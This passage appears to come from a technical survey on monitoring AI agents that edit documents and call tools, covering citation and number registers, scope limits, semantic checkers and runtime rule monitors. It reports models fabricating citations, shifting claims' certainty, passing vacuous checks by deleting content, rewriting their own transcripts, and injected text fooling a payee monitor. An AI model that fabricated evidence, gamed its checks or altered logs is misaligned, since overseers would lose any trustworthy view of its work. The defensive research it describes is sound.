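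The other checks depend on this one. If an agent writes 800 in the report and then changes the experiment log to match, the wrong number will pass any comparison with the log.

Outside providers can also cryptographically sign the values they supply. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, proposes this as an extension of a method for checking numbers, so that a program can detect altered values. Neither a hash nor a signature shows that the value was correct to begin with.

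### What a register has to contain

An edited document passes the basic register check if every reference it cites and every number it contains is registered. How much protection this gives depends on what each register entry records and who can add entries.

*ARIS* (2026), which describes a system of research agents, splits a citation audit into three questions: whether the cited paper exists, whether its authors, year, venue and title are right, and whether it establishes the claim it is cited for. A program can answer the first two by looking the paper up. *PaperClaw* (2026) describes a validator that searches for each bibliography entry by identifier in one scholarly index and by title in another, then labels the entry verified, mismatched, not found or unknown.

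An experiment in *Paper Pilot* (2026) shows why it is not enough to check that a citation's identifier exists. Two OpenAI models wrote literature reviews on six topics each and had to include a citation for every topic, but the four papers supplied with each task covered only four of the topics. When GPT-5.2 could also cite from memory, it fabricated 34 of its 135 distinct citations. Seven of these had identifiers that did not exist. The other 27 had the identifiers of real papers but the wrong authors or year, so a check that only looked up identifiers would have passed them.

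The older GPT-4o mini fabricated no citations, but it wrote confidently about all 60 of its unsupported topics without citing anything. A register check passes this output because the text contains no citations to look up.

Neither model fabricated a citation when the prompt restricted citations to the supplied papers and asked for a placeholder where none applied. The same kind of prompt was less effective for numbers. In a preliminary test on made-up data, 8 of the 211 numbers that GPT-5.2 reported matched nothing it had received. A developer therefore needs the check even if the prompt contains the rule.

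A bare list of permitted numbers is also weak because a number can be right in one sentence and wrong in another. Solatorio ties each number to a record of what it measures, for which country or other entity, at what time and in what unit. For example, one record gives the Philippines' economic growth in 2024 as 5.7%. The model attaches the record's identifier to the number as it writes, and a program compares the number with the value in the record under a stated policy. A strict policy requires 5.7, while one that rounds to whole numbers also accepts 6. A policy can also allow a small deviation if the text includes a word like "about".

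The program that displays the text adds the "verified" mark, so the model cannot forge one by typing a tick. A number without an identifier counts as unverified even if it is correct. If the 200 in the test report carried its record's identifier, an 800 with the same identifier would fail the check, even if 800 were the right value elsewhere. Such records could also trace a payee's account number in a payment to its origin. The method covers only the numbers that the model tags, and the sentence around a verified number can still misdescribe it.

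### PatchWrite's two checks

*PatchWrite* combines a simple register check with a limit on how much text one edit can replace. It is the editing step of Solus, a writing tool for researchers, and it works on papers in LaTeX, a text format that the program pdflatex compiles into a PDF. The model sees the source with numbered lines and returns a command, EDIT N M, followed by new text. The system replaces lines N to M, at most 40 of them, to produce a candidate version, which has to pass two checks:

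- The compile check runs pdflatex and searches its log for fatal errors. The existence of a PDF is not enough, because pdflatex often produces one despite a syntax error.
- The evidence check looks up every citation key, the short label that points to a bibliography entry. The key must be in the bibliography, in a separate list of citations or in the current version of the paper. Every empirical number must be in the experiment log.

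If the candidate passes both, it becomes the current version. Otherwise the file on disk stays exactly as it was.

The main test used 24 short articles and eight kinds of fault, including an invented citation, two swapped numbers and an unmatched bracket. This gave 192 damaged files. Each file had four scripted repairs, for a total of 768 jobs, and the test used no language model.

| Scripted repair | Accepted | Unrelated "12 layers" line preserved |
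|---|---|---|
| Rewrites the whole section | 192 of 192 | 0 of 192 |
| Replaces only the faulty line | 192 of 192 | 192 of 192 |
| Inserts a command that forces a LaTeX error | 0 of 192 | 192 of 192 |
| Replaces the faulty line and adds an invented citation, with the evidence check off | 192 of 192 | 192 of 192 |

The scripts guaranteed the contrast between the first two rows, because the script for rewriting a section also changed "12 layers" to "16 layers" whatever fault it was repairing. The test therefore does not measure how often a real model makes such a change. It confirms that an edit confined to one line leaves the other lines unchanged, that the compile check rejects broken source, and that an invented citation gets through when the evidence check is off.

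The narrow edit, which is a form of scope check, protected the unrelated line. The evidence check did not. According to the reported results, all 192 rewritten papers passed it with the wrong number of layers, perhaps because it does not treat a design setting as an empirical number.

In a second run, the language model Qwen3.7-plus wrote the edits itself. It received the numbered source, the experiment log and a one-line description of the fault, and had one attempt at each of the 192 files. The system accepted 144 edits, or 75%. It rejected the other 48 because the model tried to remove an unwanted line by replacing it with nothing, and the edit format requires at least one line of replacement text.

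In ordinary use, the system responds to a rejected edit by rewriting the whole section so that the job can finish. This rewrite can accidentally change any other line in the section.

The developer then told the model to turn an unwanted line into a comment, which LaTeX ignores. Acceptance rose to 100%, but the share of accepted edits that fixed the fault fell from 93.75% to 84.9%. Most of the remaining failures came from the scoring. In all 24 files with an undefined command, the model commented the command out, but the test still counted the fault because the command's name was in the text. The number of files that passed the strict test rose from 135 to 163 because the system accepted more edits.

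The new instruction did not work equally well for every model. With Kimi K2.6, the system still rejected 24 of 192 edits, 23 of them because of an unclosed quotation block. It had rejected none of Qwen's edits for that reason.

The register can miss a genuine citation used in the wrong sentence. In one edit, Qwen had to repair an invented citation in a sentence about accuracy and replaced it with a genuine key that belonged to a sentence about the encoder. The check accepted the edit because the key was in the bibliography. The check would also accept an invented work that someone had added to the bibliography, although a lookup in an outside index should catch that.

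A register can also be incomplete. The evidence check failed in 45 of 157 recorded checks on real drafts in Solus, each time because a number in a table was missing from the experiment log. Either the model had invented the number or nobody had logged it, and the records do not show which was more common.

### Requiring old citations and numbers to remain

PatchWrite's evidence check examines the new text but does not require any of the old content to remain. An edit that replaced a paragraph and its four citations with one uncited sentence could pass both checks.

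The system in *Science or Slop?* (Lee et al., 2026) also checks for losses. It revises AI-written papers to remove weaknesses such as sentences that repeat an earlier section and tables that no other section mentions. An editing model works on one file at a time for up to three rounds. A reviewing model compares each changed paragraph with the original paper, the experiment results and the code. The system restores the old paragraph unless the reviewer explicitly approves the new one.

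After each round, a program compares the paper with the original version. Any of the following disqualifies the round:

- The paper cites a work that it did not cite before, or no longer cites one that it did.
- A citation dangles, meaning that its key no longer leads to a bibliography entry.
- A cross-reference points to a label that does not exist.
- A number from the original body text no longer appears.
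- The body has less than 0.8 or more than 1.25 times as many words as the original.

Some other changes, such as a new number or a removed label, are only flagged for inspection because they may be legitimate. The original serves as a fixed baseline for all three rounds.

Oh and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. Without the reviewing model, 23% of rounds broke a preservation guard. With the reviewer but without descriptions of the weaknesses or their locations, 17% did. With the full system, none did. In that 17% of rounds, some edits broke a guard even though the reviewer had approved them, so a model's review does not seem to make fixed checks redundant. The reviewer also made the revisions more cautious, and the papers ended further from human-written ones on the researchers' measure of weaknesses (0.17, compared with 0.11 without review).

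Two edits from a simpler method without review show what these checks can miss. In one paper, the editing model rewrote a repeated sentence and dropped its four citations. The check on cited works would detect this only if the paper cited those works nowhere else. In another paper, which lacked concrete examples, the model invented one about a rubber ball falling five metres. Adding an example removes nothing, so the checks would only have flagged its new numbers. The full system's editor also inserted an unsupported example in that paper, but the reviewer had it removed, and the final text stated that the paper shows no individual cases.

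### Results on the five test edits

A monitor can require each old citation and number to appear somewhere in the new version, or to appear as often as before. The table shows how the five test edits fare under the basic register check and these two additions. The results are for a case where the register contains everything in the baseline report, 200 and 800 both occur elsewhere in that report, only section 7 cited its three sources, and the repetition removed in edit D included some citations. For edits A, B and C, the request adds the new date to the register and allows the old one to be removed.

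| Edit | Everything is in the register | Every old item still appears | Every old item appears as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: corrects the date | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| B: also drops section 7 | Pass (miss) | Fail | Fail |
| C: also turns 200 into 800 | Pass (miss) | Pass (miss) | Fail |
| D: merges sections 4 and 5 | Pass | Pass | Fail (false alarm) |
| E: reverses a claim in section 6 | Pass (miss) | Pass (miss) | Pass (miss) |

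B passes the basic check because everything left in the report is in the register. A check that the old citations remain would catch B. The basic check would catch C only if 800 were not a registered value, and a report with 50 numbers can easily contain 800 somewhere else.

Counting occurrences catches C but also flags D, because cutting repetition removes repeated citations. Counting would also miss the change in PatchWrite's test that swapped an accuracy with its baseline. To detect a swap, the monitor has to match the old and new passages and compare their numbers by position. This works well for text that should stay the same, but a merged section has no fixed positions to compare.

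E passes all three checks, as it passed the checks on structure, scope and size. A program that also counted words such as "not", "may" and "only" would catch E, because a "not" has disappeared. But it would also flag a harmless change from "did not reduce" to "failed to reduce", and no word list covers every way of strengthening a claim. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) uses a model to rewrite sentences so that they overstate the evidence while keeping the numbers, the names and almost the same length.

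### How often rewriting changes a claim

Models make changes like this without being told to. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, five models paraphrased single sentences that reported scientific findings. Depending on the model, 37.5% to 64% of the paraphrases expressed a different degree of certainty from the original. In one example, a radiology report named a lung disease as a possible explanation, and the paraphrase presented it as the cause.

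Instructions to preserve the meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the same certainty lowered the average rate for scientific findings from 50.6% to 40.1%. They also made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common, but that balance doesn't help a monitor that has to judge one edit at a time.

These rates come from another model, GPT-5.4 mini, which compared the certainty of the two versions. People given the same task agreed only weakly, with a score of about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. The model matched the average human judgement better than a typical participant did. But no monitor can match everyone's judgement when people disagree this much about whether an edit changed a claim's certainty.

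General measures of content preservation are unlikely to detect such changes. *Style over Substance?* (2026) rewrote scientific papers to sound more or less confident. AlignScore, an automatic measure of whether two texts agree in content, still rated the rewrites between 0.895 and 0.982 out of 1. The researchers wanted high scores because they meant to change only the tone, and many sentences had not changed at all.

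### A semantic checker for paragraph edits

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement*, tried to check claims directly. To study programs that predict whether a conference will accept a paper, they needed rewrites that improved the presentation without changing the content. In a pilot, a model produced 28 rewrites of whole papers, none of which passed the checks. The rewrites had changed hedges, altered claims of novelty or presented goals as achievements.

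They therefore switched to edits of single paragraphs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna proposed up to 24 per paper, with instructions to keep every fact, number, citation and hedge. Each edit had to pass two checks. A fixed program compared the numbers, equations, citations, cross-references, headings and tables before and after the edit, including how often each occurred. The semantic checker, a second model called GPT-6.1 Sol, received the original paper with the old and new paragraphs and judged whether the claims had the same strength, scope and attribution.

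Of 4,712 proposed edits, 90.9% passed the fixed check, but only 70.5% also passed the semantic check. The semantic checker rejected about 22% of the edits that had kept every number and citation. These rates help explain why the whole-paper rewrites failed. If each paragraph had a 70.5% chance of passing, independently of the others, a ten-paragraph rewrite would pass only about 3% of the time.

Edits that pass individually can fail when combined. Yang and Wang combined up to eight approved edits in one paper and ran the semantic checker on each complete result. The checker rejected 25 of 708 combinations.

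To test the checker, they planted 20 corruptions that changed claims, hedges, attributions or aims but kept the numbers, and it rejected all 20. This is a small sample. A checker that missed one in ten such corruptions would still catch all 20 about 12% of the time. Planted corruptions may also be easier to notice than the changes a model makes by accident.

Further tests found errors that the first checker had missed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 rechecked a sample that included 1,002 items the first checker had passed, and disputed 30 of them. One of the two researchers examined those 30 and judged 13 invalid and one uncertain. Ten of the 13 had also passed the fixed check. This method cannot find errors that both models missed.

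The same researcher inspected a random sample of approved items without seeing the checkers' verdicts. All 20 paragraph edits and all 59 combinations were valid, but six of the 20 deletions of evidence were invalid. All six left the text incoherent, for example with an empty heading or a count of experiments that no longer matched the text.

None of these tests gives the miss rate for natural edits. The inspection estimates the share of approved edits that are bad, which can be low even when the checker misses many bad edits. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 edits are bad because they change a claim, and the checker rejects 40 of those 50 and nothing else. Then 10 of the 960 approved edits are bad, which is about 1%, but the checker has missed 20% of the bad edits. To measure the miss rate, people would have to judge a sample of all proposed edits, including the rejected ones.

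A developer can automate part of this work by recording each claim's status in advance. *Paper Pilot* labels every claim as a supported fact, an inference, an assumption or a placeholder for missing information. An assumption may not become a fact without reclassification, and the manuscript's owner must approve removing an uncertainty label. A program can detect a changed label, but a model or a person still has to assign the labels and notice when a claim's wording no longer fits its label.

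## Contracts on tool calls and sequences of actions

The checks on structure, size and sources all compare two versions of a document. For an email or a deletion on another company's server, the monitor has no second version to compare, so it has to evaluate the tool call from its name, its arguments and the agent's earlier actions.

### Rules on a single call

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language for rules of this kind. Each rule has a trigger, a predicate and a response. The trigger is an event, such as a bank transfer the agent is about to make. The predicate is a yes-or-no test written in ordinary code, such as whether the recipient is outside the user's family. If the answer is yes, AgentSpec carries out the response, which can be to stop the agent, ask the user, run a predefined action or tell the model to reconsider. A rule for an editing agent could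 trigger when the agent is about to overwrite a file, test whether the file is outside the drafts folder, and ask the user if it is.

Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions, 30 for each of 25 kinds of risk, and report that AgentSpec stopped over 90% of unsafe programs. Their counts for each category add up to 422 programs that the agent tried to run, and the rules flagged 333 (79%) of them. The share rises to 91% without two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the risk. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and let 58 of them run because they were harmless.

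One of the 25 categories was deleting sensitive files. The agent refused all 30 of those requests, so the experiment never tested the rule most relevant to destructive edits.

In a second test, AgentSpec stopped a household robot from carrying out any hazardous task, but the robot's completion rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Testing a predicate took about 3 milliseconds or less, while an average run took 10 to 25 seconds.

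A language model can also write the rules. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 caught 87% of the risky code in cases the model had not seen. They missed some of the rest because one rule protected only the configuration files named in the examples. Another rule, meant to prevent harmful spills, banned a robot from pouring anything, even water onto a houseplant.

### Rules over history

Whether a deletion is acceptable often depends on what happened before it. An AgentSpec predicate can read the agent's earlier actions, but the developer has to write the code that searches them. Temporal logic provides a standard notation for such rules, and existing monitors can check any rule written in a suitable form of it. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, use it for rules that require approval before a risky action. For destructive actions, the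 rule is

□ ∀o (destructive(o) → ◆ approved(o))

The square means "at every point in the run", ∀o means "for every object o", and the black diamond means "now or at some earlier point". The rule requires that whenever the agent takes a destructive action on any object, someone has already approved that action. The variable o ties each approval to one object. Without it, permission to delete an old draft would also cover every later deletion.

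Under the rule as written, an approval never expires. If the user approves deleting a temporary file on Monday and the agent later fills that file with useful work, the rule still permits the deletion on Friday. Metric temporal logic can add a time limit to the diamond. Kekatos and colleagues tested a rule that allows an agent to export data only if the user consented within the past 24 hours. The monitor passed an export made 12 hours after consent, flagged one made after 48 hours, and passed a third made 10 hours after the user consented again. They had to write the test logs themselves because the recorded agent runs they studied had no timestamps.

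A developer can make each approval valid for only one deletion by using the "since" operator to require that the agent has taken no destructive action on the object since the last approval.

### ContrAgent's contracts

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, which adds an assumption to each rule. An assume-guarantee contract combines an assumption about the agent's environment with a guarantee about the agent's own behaviour. It resembles Meyer's precondition and postcondition, but it covers a whole run. For example, if a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, the agent must issue refunds only within the authorised limit.

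A contract starts active. It becomes idle if the environment breaks the assumption in a way that no later event can repair, because the agent is then no longer bound by the guarantee. It fails if the agent irreparably breaks the guarantee while the assumption can still hold. Distinguishing idle contracts from failed ones helps a developer find out whether the environment or the agent caused a problem.

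The agent may still have a duty to fulfill under an active contract. For example, if a contract requires every deletion to be eventually followed by a backup, it stays active after a deletion and fails only if the session ends without a backup. ContrAgent reminds the agent of outstanding duties before the session ends, but the agent may ignore the reminder. A stricter contract can require the backup to be the next action, in which case ContrAgent blocks any other action the agent proposes.

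When ContrAgent blocks a call, it sends the agent a message identifying the contract involved and, where possible, a next step, such as checking the refund policy first. Xiao and colleagues tested it on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service procedures, with 40 tasks in each of seven domains. The procedures permit some requests and forbid others.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
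|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model as the agent, putting the procedure in the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. Prompting also worked less well for long procedures. On tasks with ten or more constraints, the prompted agent refused so often that it completed only 18% of the permitted ones.

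These results show how well ContrAgent enforces rules that are already precise. The contracts came from the benchmark's procedures, which are structured enough to convert directly into logic, unlike a request to improve a report.

ContrAgent also checked recorded customer-service runs in three τ²-bench domains. Depending on the domain, Claude 3.7 completed 25% to 60% of tasks correctly in all four attempts, but it broke a rule at least once on every one of those tasks. Most violations broke the same rule, which forbids writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. With that rule left out, Claude 3.7 completed 59%, 26% and 19% of tasks in the three domains correctly and without violations in all four attempts. A violation count therefore means little unless it is broken down by rule.

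### Soteria's verified plans

Blocking a call can leave an agent stuck, especially if it has already taken steps it cannot reverse. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai et al., 2026) therefore has the model write a plan, which a program checks before the agent calls any tool.

The plan lists the tool calls, their order and the conditions for each branch. Every tool has a contract with a precondition and a postcondition, and other rules govern sequences of calls. Dafny, an automatic program verifier, checks that each call meets its precondition, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path through it follows the rules. In one example, a plan for cancelling a flight booking looks up the reservation, confirms that it is less than 24 hours old, and cancels it, but omits the airline's required check that the passenger has not already flown part of the journey. The verifier rejects the plan and identifies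 the broken rule, and the model tries again, up to eight times.

The agent may still depart from its plan, and some plans never pass every check. A monitor therefore tests each call against the same contracts and rules while the agent works. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can use the rest of the plan to find another way to finish the task.

On 207 tasks with four models, agents guarded by Soteria broke no rules. Agents with no safeguard, or with one of three others including AgentSpec, avoided violations in at most 93% of tasks on any benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation under Soteria, compared with 56% under the best alternative. The gap was smaller in five repeated runs with GPT-5.4-mini and fewer planning attempts, where Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

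The absence of violations mostly follows from the design, because the monitor enforces the same rules that the researchers used for scoring. They also corrected some rules while auditing the results. The monitor guarantees that the agent follows these rules, and the verified plans mainly help it finish its tasks. When the researchers switched the monitor off but kept the plans, GPT-5.4-mini broke a rule in 20% of the airline tasks and Gemini 3 Flash in 42%.

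Forty-three of the tasks involved files, documents and terminal commands. Their rules included the following:

- Before writing a file, read it or list a directory.
- Before deleting a file, list a directory.
- After writing or editing a file, read it back.
- Never delete common data files, such as spreadsheets and PDFs.
- Never run a database delete statement without a "where" clause.

Without safeguards, Gemini 3 Flash broke at least one rule in 21 of the 43 tasks. In one, it fetched a list of experiments and then wrote a results file without checking whether the file already existed or reading it back. These tasks involved no attacker, so the failures are closer to ordinary editing mistakes than those in most tests of agent safeguards.

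Soteria also reduced the number of tasks that two of the models completed here. If violations are ignored, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 13 of the 43 tasks without safeguards and 8 with Soteria, and Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 7 to 4. Gemini completed one more task with Soteria, and GPT-5.4-mini completed the same number. In many of the tasks completed without safeguards, the agent broke a rule, but an agent that doesn't read a file back has not necessarily damaged it.

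### Deriving rules from a request

He and colleagues spent a few hours writing and checking the rules for each benchmark. A developer can reuse such rules across tasks, but the rules cannot cover what a user wants from a particular edit. In *RefineAct* (Batole, Khomh and Rajan, 2026), a language model instead derives the rules from each request.

In RefineAct, the model first extracts the user's goal and constraints, then breaks the goal into steps with preconditions and postconditions. A verifier keeps a list of the postconditions satisfied so far and blocks any action whose precondition is not on the list. RefineAct also looks for risky commands. For example, if the user asks for a database update and forbids deleting data without permission, it rejects a command that would delete a table and suggests altering the table instead.

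RefineAct reduced the share of failures from 77% to 39% on 144 tasks from ToolEmu, a benchmark that uses a language model to simulate an agent's tools. Average task quality rose from 1.0 to 1.9 on a scale from 0 to 3, and agents corrected themselves after 68% of blocked actions. RefineAct targets actions that depart from the user's intention, so it is more relevant to destructive edits than a defence against attackers would be.

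The approach still depends on the model understanding the request, because the program that checks the derived rules checks only their syntax. The verifier also updates its list after each approved action without a full model of the outside system, so it might count a backup that silently failed as successful.

Existing agents have many checks, but these often leave gaps. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang et al., 2026) examined 496 places in 40 open-source agent systems where a program calls a language model and uses its reply. In 82% of these places, the program had checks both before and after the call, but only 5.3% met every expected constraint. AI agents derived these constraints without seeing the code, and human reviewers checked them. The standard is demanding because missing a single constraint counts as a failure.

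An approval check can go wrong by treating an unclear reply as approval. STORM, a system that writes research articles, asks a model whether a topic is acceptable and tells it to answer "Yes." or "No.", with a reason for a refusal. The program then tests only whether the reply starts with "No", so it accepts the topic if the model writes "no" in lower case or doesn't answer the question. A monitor for destructive actions should allow an action only if the reply is a clear yes.

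### Rules tested on recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs through existing monitors to test rules that depend on what happened earlier in a run. They wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before one kind of risky action: destroying something, disabling a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or setting.

The recordings came from three benchmarks. In AgentDojo, an attacker hides instructions in emails and other material that the agent reads. STAC contains 483 chains of tool calls that look harmless individually but lead to a harmful final step. R-Judge contains 571 runs labelled safe or unsafe.

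For GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) and 36 of 123 benign runs (29.3%, 95% confidence interval 22.0% to 37.8%). The first flag came before the final harmful call in 52.4% of the successful attacks, and only at that call in another 17.7%. Kekatos and colleagues consider these rules suitable for selecting runs for human review, but too imprecise for blocking actions.

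On STAC, the rules flagged the harmful final step in 71.8% of chains, and three separate monitoring programs flagged exactly the same chains. STAC has no benign runs for comparison. On R-Judge, the rules flagged only 23.6% of unsafe runs and 16.3% of safe ones, because most of the harm there is in what the agent writes. ContrAgent caught 87% of R-Judge's unsafe runs, and 97% of its alarms were correct, but its contracts were based on the benchmark's own list of risks.

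None of the AgentDojo runs contains an approval, so "no payment without approval" becomes "no payment", and a simple list of forbidden tools would give the same results. The results therefore do not really measure reasoning about history. In the banking tasks, the five rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of benign runs, because paying people is a normal part of the work.

The monitor recognised approvals and risky actions by words in the tools' names, which caused another error. An early version treated any name containing "ack" as an acknowledgement, so it counted adding or removing a user in the messaging app Slack as an approval. This silenced every later rule in that run. Correcting this and a related error raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1%.

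### Tying a rule to the payee

A more precise rule uses information that the recordings do contain. Instead of flagging every payment, the monitor flags a payment to p only if p has not appeared earlier as a sender or recipient in account data:

transfer(p) ∧ ¬◆ known_payee(p)

In one pair of runs, the agent reads its inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. One run pays a supplier listed in those transactions, and the other pays an attacker whose account number appears only in the text of an email. Both runs use the same sequence of tools, so the monitor must compare the payee with the earlier results. The table also includes a similar rule for email recipients.

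| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any payment | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Payment to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Any outgoing message | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The payment rules were tested on only 25 benign runs, so the exact rates are uncertain. Across 700 benign banking runs with various models, the more precise rule raised 75 fewer false alarms than the general rule. It cannot raise new ones because it flags only payments that the general rule also flags.

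ContrAgent had far fewer false alarms on AgentDojo. In a replay of recorded runs from 22 models, it reduced the attack success rate from 18.0% to 5.3% and wrongly blocked 0.8% of legitimate work. However, it took the list of legitimate recipients partly from the benchmark's reference solutions. In ordinary use, the user or developer would have to supply that information.

### False entries in the history

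An attacker can exploit the payee rule by writing some of the text that the monitor treats as history. The rule's first version treated a payee as known if the account number had appeared in text formatted like account data. Kekatos and colleagues added one such line to each run that the monitor had flagged. The monitor then accepted the attacker's payee in 94% of 403 banking runs and the attacker's address in 99% of 203 office runs.

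They closed this gap by trusting a value only if it was returned in response to a lookup the agent had made. The planted lines were not responses to any lookup, so none of them worked anymore. Detection and false alarms stayed the same. The defence would not stop an attacker who could forge a lookup or control the tool that responds to it.

The two versions gave identical results without planted text, so an ordinary test could not have shown which one was safe. The same principle applies to edits, so a claim in a file that the user has approved a deletion should not count as approval.

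### What the trace has to record

Kekatos and colleagues conclude that what the trace records limits a monitor as much as the language of its rules does. Explicit approvals appeared in none of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs, 6 of the 483 STAC chains and 2 of the 571 R-Judge runs. None of the three benchmarks recorded real times, the state before and after an action, or whether the action was reversible. About a third to a half of the runs identified the object of an action.

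They propose recording twelve fields for each event:

- the time, the actor and the session
- the tool, the action, the object and the recipient
- the source of the information and how far the monitor may trust it
- an identifier for the approval
- the state before and after the action

Adding an approval field is not enough if the user has no chance to approve anything. AgentDojo gives the user one message, at the start of each run. On τ-bench, where users exchange about seven messages with the agent, 52.5% of runs contained clear permission before the agent changed anything. An agent that works unattended for hours also gives the user no chance to approve its changes, unless it pauses to ask.

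### Applying these rules to edits

Most of the recorded runs involve attacks. An attacker usually introduces something unrelated to the request, such as a new account number, which the payee rule detects. In edits B to E, the agent makes an honest mistake in the report that the user asked it to change, so it has permission and nothing about the target is suspicious. The 29.3% false-alarm rate comes from tasks such as paying bills and answering email, so it does not predict how often similar rules would interrupt an editor.

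Soteria's file rules would not detect the damage either. An agent could follow all of them by reading the report, writing a version without section 7 and reading that version back. The rule to read the file back gives the agent a chance to notice the missing section but doesn't require it to.

Approval rules are more useful for outright deletions. A rule requiring approval to delete each storage volume could have stopped the PocketOS deletion if the monitor had seen the call. In the Windows incident, a rule requiring approval to delete the old mirror would not have protected the live project unless the monitor had also followed the links.

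Kekatos and colleagues suggest tying an approval to the exact payee and amount, though their recordings lacked the data to test this. For a document, the equivalent is approval to remove a particular section from a particular version. If someone adds findings to the section before the agent deletes it, the approval no longer applies. The monitor can enforce this by storing a hash of the approved version and comparing it with the file's hash just before the deletion.

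A developer can also use the state before and after each call to attach the earlier content checks to the editing tool as postconditions. Soteria checks postconditions after the tool runs and stops the agent if one fails. Stopping the agent does not restore lost text, so a monitor for files still needs staging.

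## Passing the check without preserving the content

A postcondition on the editing tool protects a document only if the edits that pass it have kept the content. A flawed check can let an honest mistake through. An agent can also work towards passing the check instead of doing what the user wanted, and outside text, such as a sentence in the document addressed to a model judge, can mislead the monitor. A developer can fix a flawed check by correcting its code, but protecting a sound check from the agent or from outside text requires limiting what each can influence.

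Bhardwaj and colleagues looked for flawed checks in their own software, a catalogue of 69 automated tasks in areas such as law, finance, medicine and programming. In each task, an agent edits some files, and a separate program, the gate, passes or rejects the result. After a rejection, the agent tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts. The gate reads the files but not the agent's account of its work. The researchers prove that no task can end as "done" unless the log contains a passing verdict from its gate. The proof doesn't show that the gate was right to pass the work, and many gates turned out to be flawed.

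### Checks that pass when the content is missing

A check is vacuous if it passes when the thing it checks is absent. The term comes from model checking, where a formula can hold merely because the situation it describes never arises. If a check passes on a missing or empty file, an agent can complete the task in one attempt by deleting the file.

In one task in the catalogue, the agent had to repair a ledger that did not reconcile. The gate required debits to equal credits and every transaction to have a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions, because both totals are zero and there are no transactions without a category. The prompt included an instruction not to delete rows, but no check enforced it.

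Sometimes a gate's own code causes it to find nothing to check. Another gate was supposed to catch invented citations in legal documents. It built a search pattern from the abbreviations of a list of known law reporters (published series of court decisions), then looked up every citation that matched. Bhardwaj and colleagues gave it the invented case "Smith v. Jones, 500 F.3d 100", and it passed because its reporter was not on the list. The gate found no citations to look up, and therefore no invalid ones. An invented citation is more likely than a real one to name a reporter missing from the list, so the gate was more likely to skip the citations it was meant to catch.

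Reading such a gate line by line does little to reveal the fault, because each condition is a correct requirement. The fault is that a condition on every item in a collection is true when the collection is empty. The researchers found the same fault in 14 of the 2,811 test functions for their own engine. One security test checked that no tool accepted a file path. It still passed after they disabled the step that registers tools, because there were no tools left to check. An author had written another of the 14 that same day, after spending much of it fixing this fault elsewhere.

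Common invariants for documents can also hold after content has been deleted. For example, "Every citation leads to an entry in the reference list" holds for a report that has lost all its citations. An existence requirement fixes this by stating what must be present before the rest of the check counts.

| Condition | What also passes | Existence requirement to add |
|---|---|---|
| Every citation leads to an entry | A report with no citations | The original citations are still there |
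| Debits equal credits | An empty ledger | Every original transaction identifier is still there |
| All required headings are present | Headings with nothing under them | Each heading has text under it |

The repaired ledger gate uses the requirement in the second row, so it also detects the loss of a few transactions. But checking identifiers alone does not protect the amounts, and a ledger with every amount set to zero would still balance. A requirement can also be too strict. A gate that requires all 30 original citations will block an edit that removes one at the user's request.

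### Checks that rely on the agent's word

In other cases the content is present and the condition is strict, but the party being checked supplies the value that the check tests. Bhardwaj and colleagues call this self-attestation. A check on a subject s computes a value f(s) and tests whether it is acceptable. The check is self-attested if s can set f(s) whether or not s has the property being checked.

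They found three cases in unrelated parts of their system. Their engine required each passing verdict to include a reason, but it used the reason's own code to check whether the text was empty, so an empty reason could pass as a full one. The log recorded which gate made each decision, but it took that information from the gate itself. A test of the installation program used a stand-in that always reported success, although many real computers refuse that kind of installation.

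An existence requirement would not have helped, since nothing was missing. The monitor must get the value from a source that the subject doesn't control. An editing monitor therefore can't rely on a file length that the model predicted, as Roo Code once did, or on the agent's statement that it changed only one line.

The agent must also be unable to write to the check's code, its reference data, the baseline or the log. Bhardwaj and colleagues' engine examines the protected files after every turn and does not run the gate if the agent has changed one or added a settings file that affects which tests run. The researchers tested it with workers that declared success without doing anything, edited the checker or changed the test settings, and none of them reached "done".

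Logs need the same protection. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a scripted agent broke a rule about a planted password and then rewrote its own transcript. A simple keyword program, standing in for a model judge, flagged nothing in the altered transcript. A signed record outside the agent's reach still contained the missing actions. The demonstration shows that the weakness exists, but not that agents exploit it. In 40 runs with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, the model never altered its transcript.

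### From 47 defects to none, and then to 23.3%

Developers usually test a check on faults they thought of themselves, the same ones they wrote it to catch. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore generated faults without reference to the gates. They made altered copies, called mutants, of files that a gate had correctly accepted. One program emptied the file, filled it with blank space or replaced its contents with filler. It also made harmless changes, which the gates were supposed to accept. An automatic test confirmed that this program's code neither read nor ran a gate.

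Each mutant was labeled damaged or harmless before any gate was run on it. Some changes to a file make no difference, so a tester who labeled the mutants afterward might be tempted to assume that every mutant that passed the gate was harmless and discard it. That would remove all the misses, so the miss rate would always be zero.

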